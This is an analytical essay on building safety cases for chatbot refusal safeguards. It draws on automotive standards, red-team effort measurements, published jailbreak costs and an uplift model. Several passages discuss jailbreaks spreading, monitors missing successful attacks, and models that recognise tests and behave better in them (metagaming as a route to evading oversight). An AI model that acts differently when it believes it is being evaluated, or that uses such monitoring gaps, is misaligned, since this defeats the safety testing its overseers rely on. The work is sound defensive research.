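Adding safeguards does not restore the premise. Two layers that each miss 1% of harmful requests, with independent errors, will together miss 1 in 10,000 of the harmful requests that arrive by chance. Attackers search for the requests that both layers miss, so the calculation gives no reason to expect the same miss rate on the requests they send. In a passage about GPT-5.6 quoted in Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI acknowledges that no single safeguard is enough against "determined or adaptive misuse". The company therefore uses several layers, which is sensible, but their combined miss rate on ordinary traffic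 is a poor guide to how well they will stop an attacker who adapts.

### Unseen but no longer rare

A test of 3.0 million conversations has only a 0.3% chance of including a triggering condition that occurs once in 10⁹ conversations. For natural risk, missing it hardly matters. At 1.2 billion conversations a week, the condition would occur about once a week, and if the model fails half the time it does, there would be about one failure a fortnight.

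Now suppose someone notices one of those failures and posts the text, and 50,000 people paste it into the chatbot the following week. The exposure rises from one in a billion to about one in 24,000, and the number of failures to about 25,000. The model has not changed and the original test result was correct, but that result no longer describes how people use the system.

Good–Turing estimation has the same problem, because it assumes that the next conversation comes from the same population as the sample. That assumption is no longer true once people search for new classes of failure or share them.

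ISO asks for a reason to believe that test inputs represent the operational environment or a specific scenario. A developer can satisfy this for the carer by sampling real conversations in her language. The developer cannot sample attacks this way, because the relevant ones will be whatever works against the finished system, and they do not exist yet. ISO's methods also include randomised tests with deliberately wrong inputs, such as altered patches in a camera image. These tests go beyond ordinary driving and may reveal fragile behaviour, but they alter inputs at random, whereas an attacker can choose an input after watching thousands of others fail.

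### What a fix achieves

When engineers repair a natural condition, its contribution to the sum disappears, and the people who used to encounter it don't go looking for another. Attackers, however, may move to another weakness. If 1,000 people a week were exploiting one weakness and 300 of them find a second after the repair, failures fall by 70% rather than 100%. Attempts on the second weakness also rise from almost none to 300 a week, so any earlier estimate of its risk is now wrong.

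A recent outside test shows that a developer can fix a weakness quickly, but that the fix may prove little. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity group's tests of several variants of OpenAI's model before its release in November. An early variant, with the system-level biological classifiers off, rarely refused requests in the group's benchmark on evading screening. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated configurations on 6 November, and found that the updated variant refused every request in the task. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was in only one layer.

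This was a real improvement within about a week, but the perfect score was on the benchmark that had already exposed the problem, not on new requests of the same class. The episode also illustrates how an update can weaken a refusal that used to work, since earlier pre-release models, such as GPT-6 Astra, had not shown this behaviour with their classifiers off.

Repairs may still make attacks harder. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, even in long interactions, and attributes this partly to new training techniques. It bases the claim on offline tests and on a programme in which internal and external testers look for jailbreaks and the company fixes what they find.

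Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 prompts get past a model's refusals, spread evenly among 100 million possible prompts, and that the developer fixes 9,990 of them. If all 10,000 were equally common in ordinary use, the natural risk falls by 99.9%. Someone trying prompts at random now needs about 10 million attempts to find one that works, up from about 10,000. But someone who already knows one of the remaining ten still needs only one attempt. Although making these prompts harder to find is valuable, the residual-risk argument has no term for that difficulty and would include only the 99.9% reduction.

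### A model that can recognise a test

The last premise is that a system behaves in tests as it does in use. For a car, the concern is mostly that the driver will behave differently, since the radar works the same way whether or not it is being tested. ISO suggests something like double-blind testing for perception systems, in which engineers tell the test drivers that they are there to judge the sound system, so that they drive normally.

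A language model can detect signs that a conversation is a test, such as an artificial scenario or an implausibly incriminating request. If the model refuses more carefully when it detects these signs, its measured failure rate will be too low.

Suppose the model recognises 60% of test conversations as tests and never fails in those, but fails 10 times per million in the rest. The expected failure rate in testing is then 4 per million. If the model never mistakes real users' conversations for tests, the true rate is 10 per million. To support a given limit, the developer therefore needs 2.5 times as many failure-free conversations, or 7.5 million instead of 3.0 million. If the model recognised every test, no number of conversations would be enough.

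A hostile user changes p(c) by making a bad condition more common, whereas test awareness changes h(c), because the same words could get one response in a test and another in use. Test awareness would therefore leave even the carer, who has no interest in defeating the safeguards, less safe than the tests suggested. Developers can hire people to imitate hostile users, but adding more tests of a kind the model recognises would only make the misleading result look more certain.

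Signs of awareness do not prove that a model behaves differently. OpenAI studies the broader habit of metagaming, in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario. It describes metagaming as harmless in itself but a prerequisite for getting around monitoring and safeguards that depend on training. It also warns that metagaming may not stay visible in the model's written reasoning, so fewer visible signs would not necessarily mean less metagaming.

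OpenAI has accepted part of this limit on what tests can show. On 9 September it updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should consider this absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. A developer can reduce the problem by building tests from real conversations and checking whether the model can tell them from live traffic. If the model can't, the premise is reasonable for that test.

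### Adapting drivers, copied prompts and measured attacks

A defender of the automotive method could reply that road users also adapt, and that the method can handle this. In the lane-keeping example, drivers let go of the wheel because the system usually works, so exposure changes after release. ISO addresses this by treating overreliance as foreseeable misuse and adding a warning.

This is a fair correction to the idea that exposure is fixed for cars. But overreliance makes every failure more dangerous without leading drivers to seek out the worst conditions. A driver who trusts lane keeping too much does not want it to fail, and won't look for construction zones that confuse the camera. A driver who profits from crashes would be a closer parallel to an attacker, but the 2022 edition excludes anyone who uses the system to cause harm intentionally.

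Another reply is that most attackers are not inventive and mainly reuse public prompts. This seems likely for casual users. A developer can list, retest and block those prompts as known scenarios, so copied jailbreaks are the part of the problem that best suits the automotive method.

How much it helps depends on the remaining attackers. Suppose a service receives a million hostile attempts a month, of which 990,000 are copies that succeed 0.1% of the time and 10,000 are new and succeed 5% of the time. The copies cause 990 failures and the new attempts cause 500, so 1% of the attempts produce about a third of the failures. Attackers then copy the new successes the next month. The people who devise new attempts may also include those with the most harmful plans, and if so, their share of the failures understates their share of the harm.

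The most practical reply is that developers can measure attack traffic. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI lists account-level signals, monitoring and enforcement among its safeguards for GPT-5.6. With records from such systems, a company could estimate how many people try to get past its safeguards, how often they succeed and how long they persist. It could also limit attempts. If it closes an account after 20 suspicious requests, and each has a 10⁻⁴ chance of succeeding, the account's total chance of success is about 0.2%, compared with 63% over 10,000 attempts.

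Monitors are likely to miss successful attacks more often than failed ones, because the same blind spot can defeat both the safeguard and the monitor. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 attempts succeed, and monitors detect 90% of the failures but only 20% of the successes. The records will then show 200 successes among 89,300 attempts, an apparent success rate of 0.22% when the true rate is 1%. Planting known attacks in the traffic, like planting known failures in a test, would correct only part of this error.

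Even an accurate rate describes only the people who attacked last month and the methods they had then. It is probably a good basis for estimating next month's failures from copied prompts and casual attempts, if the developer updates it often. It cannot support a claim about someone who has more time than last month's attackers or has found an attack they did not.

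## Measuring attacker effort instead of exposure

Exposure is a poor guide to risk once people look for a system's weaknesses. Security engineers instead estimate how hard an attack would be. For refusals, this means measuring evasion effort, which is the time, skill and money someone needs to get harmful help despite the safeguards. A developer can measure it by paying people to try to evade the safeguards.

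### How car makers rate an attack

Under the automotive cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 (ISO, 2021), analysts work out the routes an attacker could take and rate how feasible each one is. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), feasibility is high if an attack takes little effort and very low if it takes a great deal. The standard doesn't prescribe a rating method, but an annex gives three examples. The most detailed adds up points for five factors, and Breier and Hou (2026) list the method's example point values in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*.

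| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day (0), a week (1), a month (4), six months (17), longer (19) |
| Expertise | Layman (0), proficient (3), expert (6), several kinds of expert (8) |
| Knowledge of the product | Public (0), restricted (3), confidential (7), strictly confidential (11) |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited (0), easy (1), moderate (4), difficult (10) |
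| Equipment | Standard (0), specialised (4), bespoke (7), several bespoke items (9) |

A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. If several routes lead to the same harm, analysts can use the highest feasibility rating, since an attacker will presumably take the easiest route.

This scale is too coarse for a chatbot. Someone attacking a public chatbot usually needs only public knowledge, an ordinary computer and an account, all of which score zero. An expert who needs a month scores 10, and a team with several kinds of expertise that also needs a month scores 12, so both attacks count as highly feasible. If the lone expert needs two months, the score jumps to 23 and the rating falls to low. The scale therefore gives the same rating to a safeguard that lasts ten minutes and one that lasts four weeks. Another of the annex's methods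 is based only on the attack's route, so every attack over a network gets a high rating.

Breier and Hou describe a related problem with rating attacks on car electronics. They scored four hardware attacks, and one received all four ratings, depending on who the attacker was and whether someone had already published the technique. The first attacker may need months of work, while a later attacker needs only the published procedure and the same equipment.

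European certifiers of tamper-resistant hardware score the effort of devising an attack separately from the effort of repeating it from a written script, then add the two scores. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), a draft document from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes this method. For a jailbreak, the sum would be misleading, because repeating the attack may take only a few seconds of copying and pasting. A developer should report the two scores separately.

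### From red-team hours to expected harm

Hours of effort alone don't show whether a system is safe enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could convert those hours into expected harm. It follows five steps from *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote for AI developers. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

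The hypothetical assistant can already help people cause large-scale harm. This rules out what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls an inability safety case, so the argument has to rest on the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues consider only novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they count an attempt if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

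First, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask along one route to harm. A red team, a group paid to get past the safeguards, then tries to obtain answers. Its members can reword the requests and take them in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant's answer). This produces a curve for each tester of how many requests they have fulfilled after a given number of hours.

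The developer evaluates account bans separately, because banning the testers would leave them less time to look for weaknesses. Testers get a notice when the system would have banned them, and the developer adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account. A second red team estimates that time, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that testers can't use. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours tested.

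The next part is the uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. It needs a distribution of how long novices are willing to keep trying, which Clymer and colleagues call willingness to pay. It also needs the chance of success after a given time, both without the assistant and with an unprotected version. For each case,

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average harm from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) is the distribution of time that people invest. The uplift is the expected harm with the protected assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant. (The printed equation for the second case uses the curve for the unprotected assistant, which conflicts with the paper's own definitions.)

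The red team's results determine p(t) for the protected assistant. If r requests would take a novice r/Q weeks with the unprotected version, where Q is the number of requests a week, and getting them past the safeguards takes a further E(r) weeks, then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Novices make the same progress as before, but later. The safeguards reduce harm because some novices give up before then.

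*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that red-team exercises usually end once the model produces harmful content, and that reports rarely measure what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools such as web search. Without that baseline, a developer can estimate the effort of an attack but not the harm the assistant adds.

### An example with ten attempts a year

All the numbers in this example are invented. Ten people a year make a serious attempt, and each success injures 100 people. A novice using the unprotected assistant makes ten requests a week. The red team finds that getting ten requests past the safeguards takes an extra two weeks, so one week's progress now takes three. Someone who gives up after 12 weeks gets only as far as they would have in four weeks with the unprotected assistant.

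| Time before giving up | Attempts a year | Success with no assistant | Success, unprotected | Success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 6 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 3 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 36 weeks | 1 | 6% | 30% | 10% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.16 |

The assistant adds 0.57 successes a year, or 57 injuries, without safeguards and 0.07 successes, or 7 injuries, with them. If the acceptance criterion is at most 10 added injuries a year, the assistant with safeguards meets it.

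More than half of the remaining uplift comes from the one person who keeps trying for 36 weeks. The safeguards work best against people who give up early, so the estimate depends heavily on the number of patient attackers. A developer will probably have very little data about them.

The result is also sensitive to the red team's measurement. If the extra time were one week per ten requests instead of two weeks, and the chances of success in the second and third rows became 4% and 16%, the assistant would add 19 injuries a year and fail the criterion.

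### The claims and the one-month limit

Clymer and colleagues organise the argument as a tree of claims. The top claim is that the assistant does not raise a given class of risk above a threshold. The table lists the main claims beneath it and the support they offer.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The assistant can exceed the threshold only by helping novices along the route studied | Experts' assessment of capability tests |
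| The test requests represent what those novices would ask | Expert assessment |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones | A comparison of the two systems |
| Testers are more competent than novices and have at least the same resources | Hiring standards, bonuses and access to the same tools |
| The model behaves in the evaluation as it does in use | Arguments that the possible causes of a difference are implausible |
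| The uplift model does not underestimate the risk | Expert assessment |
| The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within a month | A written policy |
| The safeguards stay in place | A written commitment |

Three of the eight claims depend entirely on expert judgement, including the one about the uplift model. The claim about the model's behaviour has also become harder to defend. One argument for it in 2025 was that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. OpenAI has since told readers of the GPT-6 Astra system card to consider its test results alongside signs that the model recognises evaluations. But Clymer and colleagues also argued that a model is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices cause large-scale harm, and that argument is unaffected.

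The one-month limit applies after release, when the developer keeps the red team working and improves the safeguards or restricts access before the estimated risk crosses the threshold. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes the assistant answer as if it had no safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still needed time to carry out their plans.

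The month starts when the developer identifies the problem, so in that simulation the developer has about two months to notice it. Someone has to report the jailbreak, or the red team has to find it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Anthropic's reporting programme for Fable 5 is only a partial remedy, because it covers just that company's cybersecurity safeguards.

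A repair also doesn't remove answers that people have already saved. In the example above, 12 weeks of work with an unprotected assistant takes 120 requests. At five minutes per request, someone with a working jailbreak could collect all the answers in ten hours. Clymer and colleagues assume that this would not help much, because novices spend most of their time on other parts of the plan and can use only a few answers a day. That is plausible if each question depends on how the last step went, but if the novice knows in advance what to ask, a month is far too long for a repair to take.

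### What testers have measured

The longest public series of measurements comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules. Sharma and colleagues published the first version in 2025, after thousands of hours of red teaming. It refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which made it hard to deploy. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a system of that older design and three successors on eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

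| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

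Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found only one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. Nobody found a technique that got the system to answer all eight questions in sufficient detail. Four techniques had achieved this against the older design, after 27 hours on average. The final system adds about 3.5% as much computation as the older design did.

Lower costs and few refusals are clear improvements, but the evidence for greater resistance is weaker than it looks in the table. The first and last systems had a total of 14 high-risk vulnerabilities. If both systems were equally easy to break per attempt, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of the 14 in the last system. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and payments between some rounds, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

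If the refusal rate is 0.05% across all traffic, it can still be much higher among people who work near a forbidden subject. In a biosecurity screening task in *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of the benign records, Claude Opus 4.8 with 6.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 with none. These figures come from different models and a specialised task, so they do not contradict Anthropic's.

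The UK's AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

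In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher from the institute attributed the 40-fold rise to companies' targeted investment rather than to more capable models. Jailbreaking one model for biological misuse took about five hours, but the researcher said robustness varies a lot between subjects, providers and forms of access. A safety case therefore needs a separate measurement for each subject it covers.

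*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures attacker effort in money. In July, FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automatically generated prompts against four models and estimated what an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimated cost for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all subjects and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so these estimates may be out of date.

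Anthropic's hours, the institute's hours and FAR.AI's dollars aren't comparable, because each group used its own requests and its own definition of success. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report against shared benchmarks, including how easily people can bypass the safeguards, how well the model performs when they do, and how often it refuses harmless prompts. GovAI wants these results for each major form of deployment, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

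An attack that gets past a model's safeguards can also make its answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attack techniques on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The attacker may therefore get worse help than the unprotected model would give, though the difference between the two techniques suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

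### When one finder tells everyone

A high average effort protects against isolated attackers much better than against a crowd. As a rough illustration, suppose that a skilled person needs 1,736 hours on average to find a high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final system. (This average is uncertain because it is based on only one discovery in that time.) Someone who spends 40 hours would have about a 2% chance of success. A thousand equally skilled people who each spend 40 hours would make about 23 discoveries between them, and if even one finder posts a discovery, others can use it.

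In the uplift model, a shared universal jailbreak cuts E(r) to almost nothing for everyone who has it. If all ten attackers in the invented example had such a jailbreak and the developer never fixed the weakness, the added harm would eventually rise from 7 injuries a year to 57.

Clymer and colleagues anticipate this. Their red team can search forums, social media and black markets, as attackers would. The developer pays for reported jailbreaks, buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might spend, and retrains models and filters on known jailbreaks every 24 hours. This is a good answer to jailbreaks that circulate publicly, since the developer can find them as easily as an attacker can, but a weaker one to jailbreaks that a small group keeps to itself, because the red team and the developer's filters may never detect them.

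### Testers, attackers and cheaper search

Red teams may also be less capable than the attackers they represent. No participant in Anthropic's paid testing programme found a universal jailbreak for the system with two filters in sequence. Experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A safety case that relied only on the programme's results would have overestimated the effort needed to find one.

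Clymer and colleagues reply that their argument concerns novices, so the testers only have to be better than novices. They would hire testers for proven skill, pay bonuses for successful attacks and exclude anyone with shares in the company. They would also replace testers who perform much worse than the others. These precautions are sensible, but they don't cover skilled attackers with their own plans. A developer needs a separate argument for those people, who may be few but would need less help.

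A second difficulty is that the uplift model assumes an assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. Automation makes this more serious, because an attacker with money can now pay for a program to do much of the searching. The novice in the safety case may have nearly $30,000, about twice FAR.AI's figure of $14,000. The novice might still fail, because that figure is a lower bound on the cost and not a price at which an attack is known to work, but it does not rule out success against even the best-defended models in the comparison. FAR.AI adds that its estimates assume a low-effort attacker, and that for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

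The red team in the safety case has the same tools and budget as novices, including other AI models, and keeps testing after release. If the testers use that budget, their curves will reflect easier search. An evaluation from six months ago will not reflect recent improvements in search, which matters because halving the evasion time in the example above turned a pass into a failure. Developers can use the same automation to find and repair weaknesses before release, so easier search need not favour attackers if developers put enough resources into this work.

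### Reading too much into a curve

Extending the curves is risky because progress against safeguards is often sudden. Suppose ten testers each spend 100 hours trying to get a model to fulfill 50 harmful requests. By hour 80, they have had eight successes in total, an average of 0.8 each, and extending that trend in a straight line gives an average of 1.0 by hour 100. At hour 90, one tester finds a technique that works on all 50 requests. If the other nine finish with one success each, the average is 5.9.

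The average is misleading even after the discovery. One tester in ten got every answer, but if an attacker needs at least 40 of them, an average of 5.9 makes it look as though nobody gets close. Clymer and colleagues partly avoid this by treating E(r) as a distribution across testers, though ten testers are too few to estimate how common such discoveries are. They also prefer continuous testing, which reduces how far the developer has to extrapolate, and recommend extrapolating more cautiously when tests are periodic.

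They describe the uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is still generally more useful than no model. Choosing cautious values for every parameter would reduce the chance of underestimating risk, but they warn it could also produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one of several possible paths. Another is to strengthen society's defences, for example by protecting critical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

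The method works best when an attacker needs many answers over several weeks, which gives the safeguards time to slow the attempt and the developer time to respond. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. Someone who wants to poison a coworker, for example, may need to learn only one dangerous dose. Several hours spent evading the safeguards may be a small obstacle to that person, and a repair within a month would probably come too late.

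## A safety case that combines the two arguments

A developer has to combine the argument from exposure with the argument from evasion effort to make one claim about a whole service. The combined case must also address quick attempts to get a single answer, which neither argument covers, and include a rule for assigning incidents that could fall under either argument.

### A numbered tree of claims

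Each claim in a safety case rests on the claims below it, and the lowest claims rest directly on evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that a system is safe outright from claims that it is safe only under specific constraints. A claim about refusals needs such constraints, including a stated operating domain and time period.

The example here is a general assistant with a billion conversations a year. All the numbers are invented, and some come from earlier examples.

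- Claim 0: In the stated domain, refusal failures will add no more than 25 serious injuries over the next year.
- Claim 1: Natural conditions will add no more than 10 of these, because the model rarely fails in ordinary use.
- Claim 2: Adversarial conditions will add no more than 15, with 10 from long projects that need many answers and 5 from quick attempts that need only one or two.
- Claim 3: The developer will notice and correct failures before they invalidate claims 1 and 2.

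| Lowest claim | Evidence | Number it must reach | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 The test conversations match real use | A random sample of live traffic | Each language, subject and length within 10% of its real share | A common kind of conversation that the test left out |
| 1.2 The model rarely fails in natural use | 4.0 million test conversations with no reported failure, if graders miss a quarter of failures | At most 1 failure per million | A reported failure in the test, or a higher Good–Turing estimate after release |
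| 1.3 Few natural failures injure anyone | Follow-up of randomly chosen failures | At most 1% | Two serious injuries among the first 20 |
| 2.1 Evading the safeguards takes a long time | Red-team results | At least 2 extra weeks per ten requests | An outsider who does it in one week |
| 2.2 The red team is as good as the attackers | A trial on an old version of the system | 9 of 10 weaknesses that outsiders had found | A universal jailbreak that only outsiders find |
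| 2.3 Long projects are rare | Threat experts' estimates and account investigations | At most 10 a year | Signs of 15 a year |
| 2.4 Quick attempts seldom succeed | Records of attack traffic | At most 5,000 successes a year | More than 1,000 recorded successes, if monitors catch one in five |
| 2.5 Few quick successes injure anyone | Follow-up and expert judgement | At most 1 in 1,000 | Two serious injuries among the first 100 |
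| 3.1 Monitoring catches enough failures | Planted failures and planted attacks | 75% of natural failures and 20% of successful attacks | Outside reports that imply lower rates |
| 3.2 Repairs come in time | Drills and repair records | One day for a published technique, 30 days for others | One late repair |
| 3.3 Updates do not undo repairs | Retests of every release | No known class fails more often than before | A repaired class that returns in live use |
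| 3.4 Every incident has a place in the tree | Independent classification | None left over | An incident that fits no claim |

The first branch allows 1,000 natural failures a year, 1% of which cause the 10 injuries. For long projects, the uplift model gave 7 injuries a year, 3 below the limit of 10. That figure would rise to 10.5 with 15 projects a year, or to 19 if the evasion time were halved. The 5,000 quick successes add 5 injuries.

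Some of the claims can be refuted statistically. If only 1% of natural failures cause an injury, the chance of two or more injuries among 20 failures is under 2%, so two injuries would be evidence against the 1% figure. Other claims can be refuted by a single event. Claim 2.2 would have failed for Anthropic's system with two filters in sequence, because only outsiders found a universal jailbreak.

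The tree still leaves out skilled attackers, as does the novice-only case by Clymer and colleagues. Until the developer has an argument about skilled attackers, claim 0 should explicitly exclude them so that nobody mistakes the omission for a low estimate of the risk they pose.

### Deciding whether an incident was natural or hostile

The two branches allow different numbers of failures, so it matters how reviewers label an incident. The example allows 250 natural failures and 1,250 quick successes in one quarter. Suppose the monitors miss nothing, and reviewers find 220 natural failures, 1,200 hostile ones and 60 that they can't classify. If the developer splits the unclear cases evenly, both branches pass, with 250 and 1,230. If the developer counts all 60 against each branch, both fail, with 280 and 1,260.

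The stricter rule is better, because people with a release to defend will tend to choose the convenient label. Each unclear incident should count only once in the total for claim 0, at the higher of the two injury rates. The reviewers should not belong to the team responsible for either branch. Two of them should classify each incident independently, so that the developer can report how often they disagree.

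The injury rates differ because many people who try jailbreaks are only curious, while someone who asks about a dose in ordinary use may act on the answer. When a person in crisis copies a jailbreak from a forum, the condition is adversarial, but the chance of injury is closer to that of a natural failure, so using the 1 in 1,000 from claim 2.5 could understate it tenfold. It would be more accurate to choose the branch by how the condition arose and the injury rate by who received the answer.

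Outside reviewers found a similar gap in a real safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company's safety framework assesses misuse, AI research ability and misalignment separately, and the reviewers pointed out that it does not cover misuse and misalignment combined. Claim 3.4 would expose such a gap only after an incident. To find such gaps before release, the developer could give reviewers 100 invented incidents and see which they cannot place.

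### When a natural failure becomes public

Suppose a user posts a conversation in which the model failed by chance. Every day, 3,000 people paste the text into the chatbot, and half of them succeed. If the developer repairs the weakness within a day, the post uses up 1,500 of the 5,000 quick successes allowed for the year. If the repair took 30 days, the post would lead to 45,000 successes and about 45 injuries, nearly twice the limit for the whole service. Claim 3.2 therefore sets a much shorter deadline for published techniques.

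Before anyone posts the text that caused a natural failure, the developer should prepare for others to reuse it. When reviewers find such a failure, the red team can check how easily someone who has read about it could reproduce it, and whether the same wording works for other harmful requests. The weakness then appears in both branches of the safety case, but this doesn't count the risk twice as long as each conversation is counted only once.

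### One over-refusal limit for both branches

A repair in one branch can cause harm that is counted in neither branch. Suppose the developer adds a strict classifier that raises the evasion time from one week to two, which cuts the injuries from long projects from 19 to 7. The assistant also receives 20 million harmless questions about medicines a year, and the classifier raises the share of these that are refused from 0.5% to 1.5%, which adds 200,000 refusals. If one in 100,000 of these added refusals leads to a serious injury, the classifier prevents 12 injuries and causes 2.

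The adversarial branch would show only the improvement, and the natural branch would also omit the 2 injuries because the model gave no harmful help. A fix for ordinary users can also weaken the defence against attackers. If the developer trains the model to answer more readily when users say they are nurses, it will refuse fewer nurses, but attackers will also claim to be nurses.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how to handle two opposite errors. A satellite system that detects wildfires must identify 95% of the active fires it images in its area. It must also produce no more false alarms than the current alert service, which averages 52 a month. Because each error has its own limit, fewer errors of one kind cannot make up for more of the other.

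The refusal case needs a similar limit, so claim 4.1 can be that the system refuses no more than 1% of harmless questions about medicines. A random sample of live traffic would provide the evidence, and a rate clearly above 1% would refute the claim. The teams working on the two branches would share this limit, so to keep the strict classifier they would have to remove 100,000 refusals a year elsewhere.

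### Harms that a total can hide

The strict classifier reduces total injuries but shifts some onto patients and carers. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen argue that a lower total is not enough to make a system acceptably safe. They imagine driving automation that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 100 people a year died before, including 15 pedestrians, 50 would die now, including 30 pedestrians.

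They propose treating safety as meeting a set of constraints, usually including a limit on risk. Other constraints can prohibit a pattern of harm, such as a concentration in one community. For example, San Francisco's fire department reported 74 robotaxi incidents, 11 of them around one small, disadvantaged district, and a citywide total would hide that concentration. Koopman (2024) adds that recalls can follow a pattern of losses, and cites a recall associated with 956 Tesla crashes and 29 deaths.

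But constraints can increase total deaths. If a rule against doubling pedestrian deaths keeps the imagined system off the road, 50 more people die each year. Koopman and Widen accept that constraints may reduce net safety. This is a good reason to have few constraints and to state the effect of each on net safety, but a weaker reason to have none. Without constraints, some people may bear added risk that they had no say in.

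For refusals, claim 4.2 could be that the model has no more than five natural failures per million conversations in any language, so one language above the limit would refute it. Under the stopping rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 600,000 failure-free conversations in each language, or about 600 relevant ones if only one conversation in 1,000 is relevant.

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument places the safety arguments for the AI model and the surrounding system beneath an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk. Developers have to justify the trade-offs to the people affected and rule out arrangements in which some groups bear only risk. Habli and colleagues also require the system to remain safe outside its defined operating context, which matters for a chatbot that accepts any text.

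### Defeaters and confidence

With the two added limits, the case has 14 lowest-level claims, all of which must hold. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found that 95% confidence in a seven-part fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks required about 99.3% confidence in each part. With 14 independent claims, the figure rises to 99.6%. A developer who is 95% sure of each claim should be only 49% sure that all of them are true.

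This kind of confidence is separate from any probability within a claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare it to a weather forecaster's record. Even when a forecast is itself a probability, people can ask how often such forecasts turn out to be right.

The calculation is too pessimistic when independent lines of evidence support a claim. If two lines each leave a 5% chance that claim 2.1 is false, and their errors are unrelated, the remaining doubt is about 0.25%. But claims 2.3 and 2.5 depend heavily on judgement, and it is hard to see how anyone could be 99.6% sure of them. The developer could instead make a weaker claim, such as 100 injuries a year rather than 25, and ask whether that level is acceptable.

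A defeater is a reason a claim or a step in the argument may be false. One defeater for claim 1.1 is that the live sample leaves out business customers who keep their conversations private. Barrett, Fox and colleagues rank defeaters by how much they affect confidence and the logic of the argument, how likely they are to prove correct, and how much work they would take to resolve.

Suppose the doubt about private customers has a 30% chance of being correct, would lower confidence by 20 percentage points if it were, and would take ten days to investigate. Its expected effect is 0.6 points per day of work. Suppose a doubt about the red team's skill has a 5% chance of being correct, would lower confidence by 60 points if it were, and would take two days to investigate. Its expected effect is 1.5 points per day, so by this simple measure the developer should investigate the red team first.

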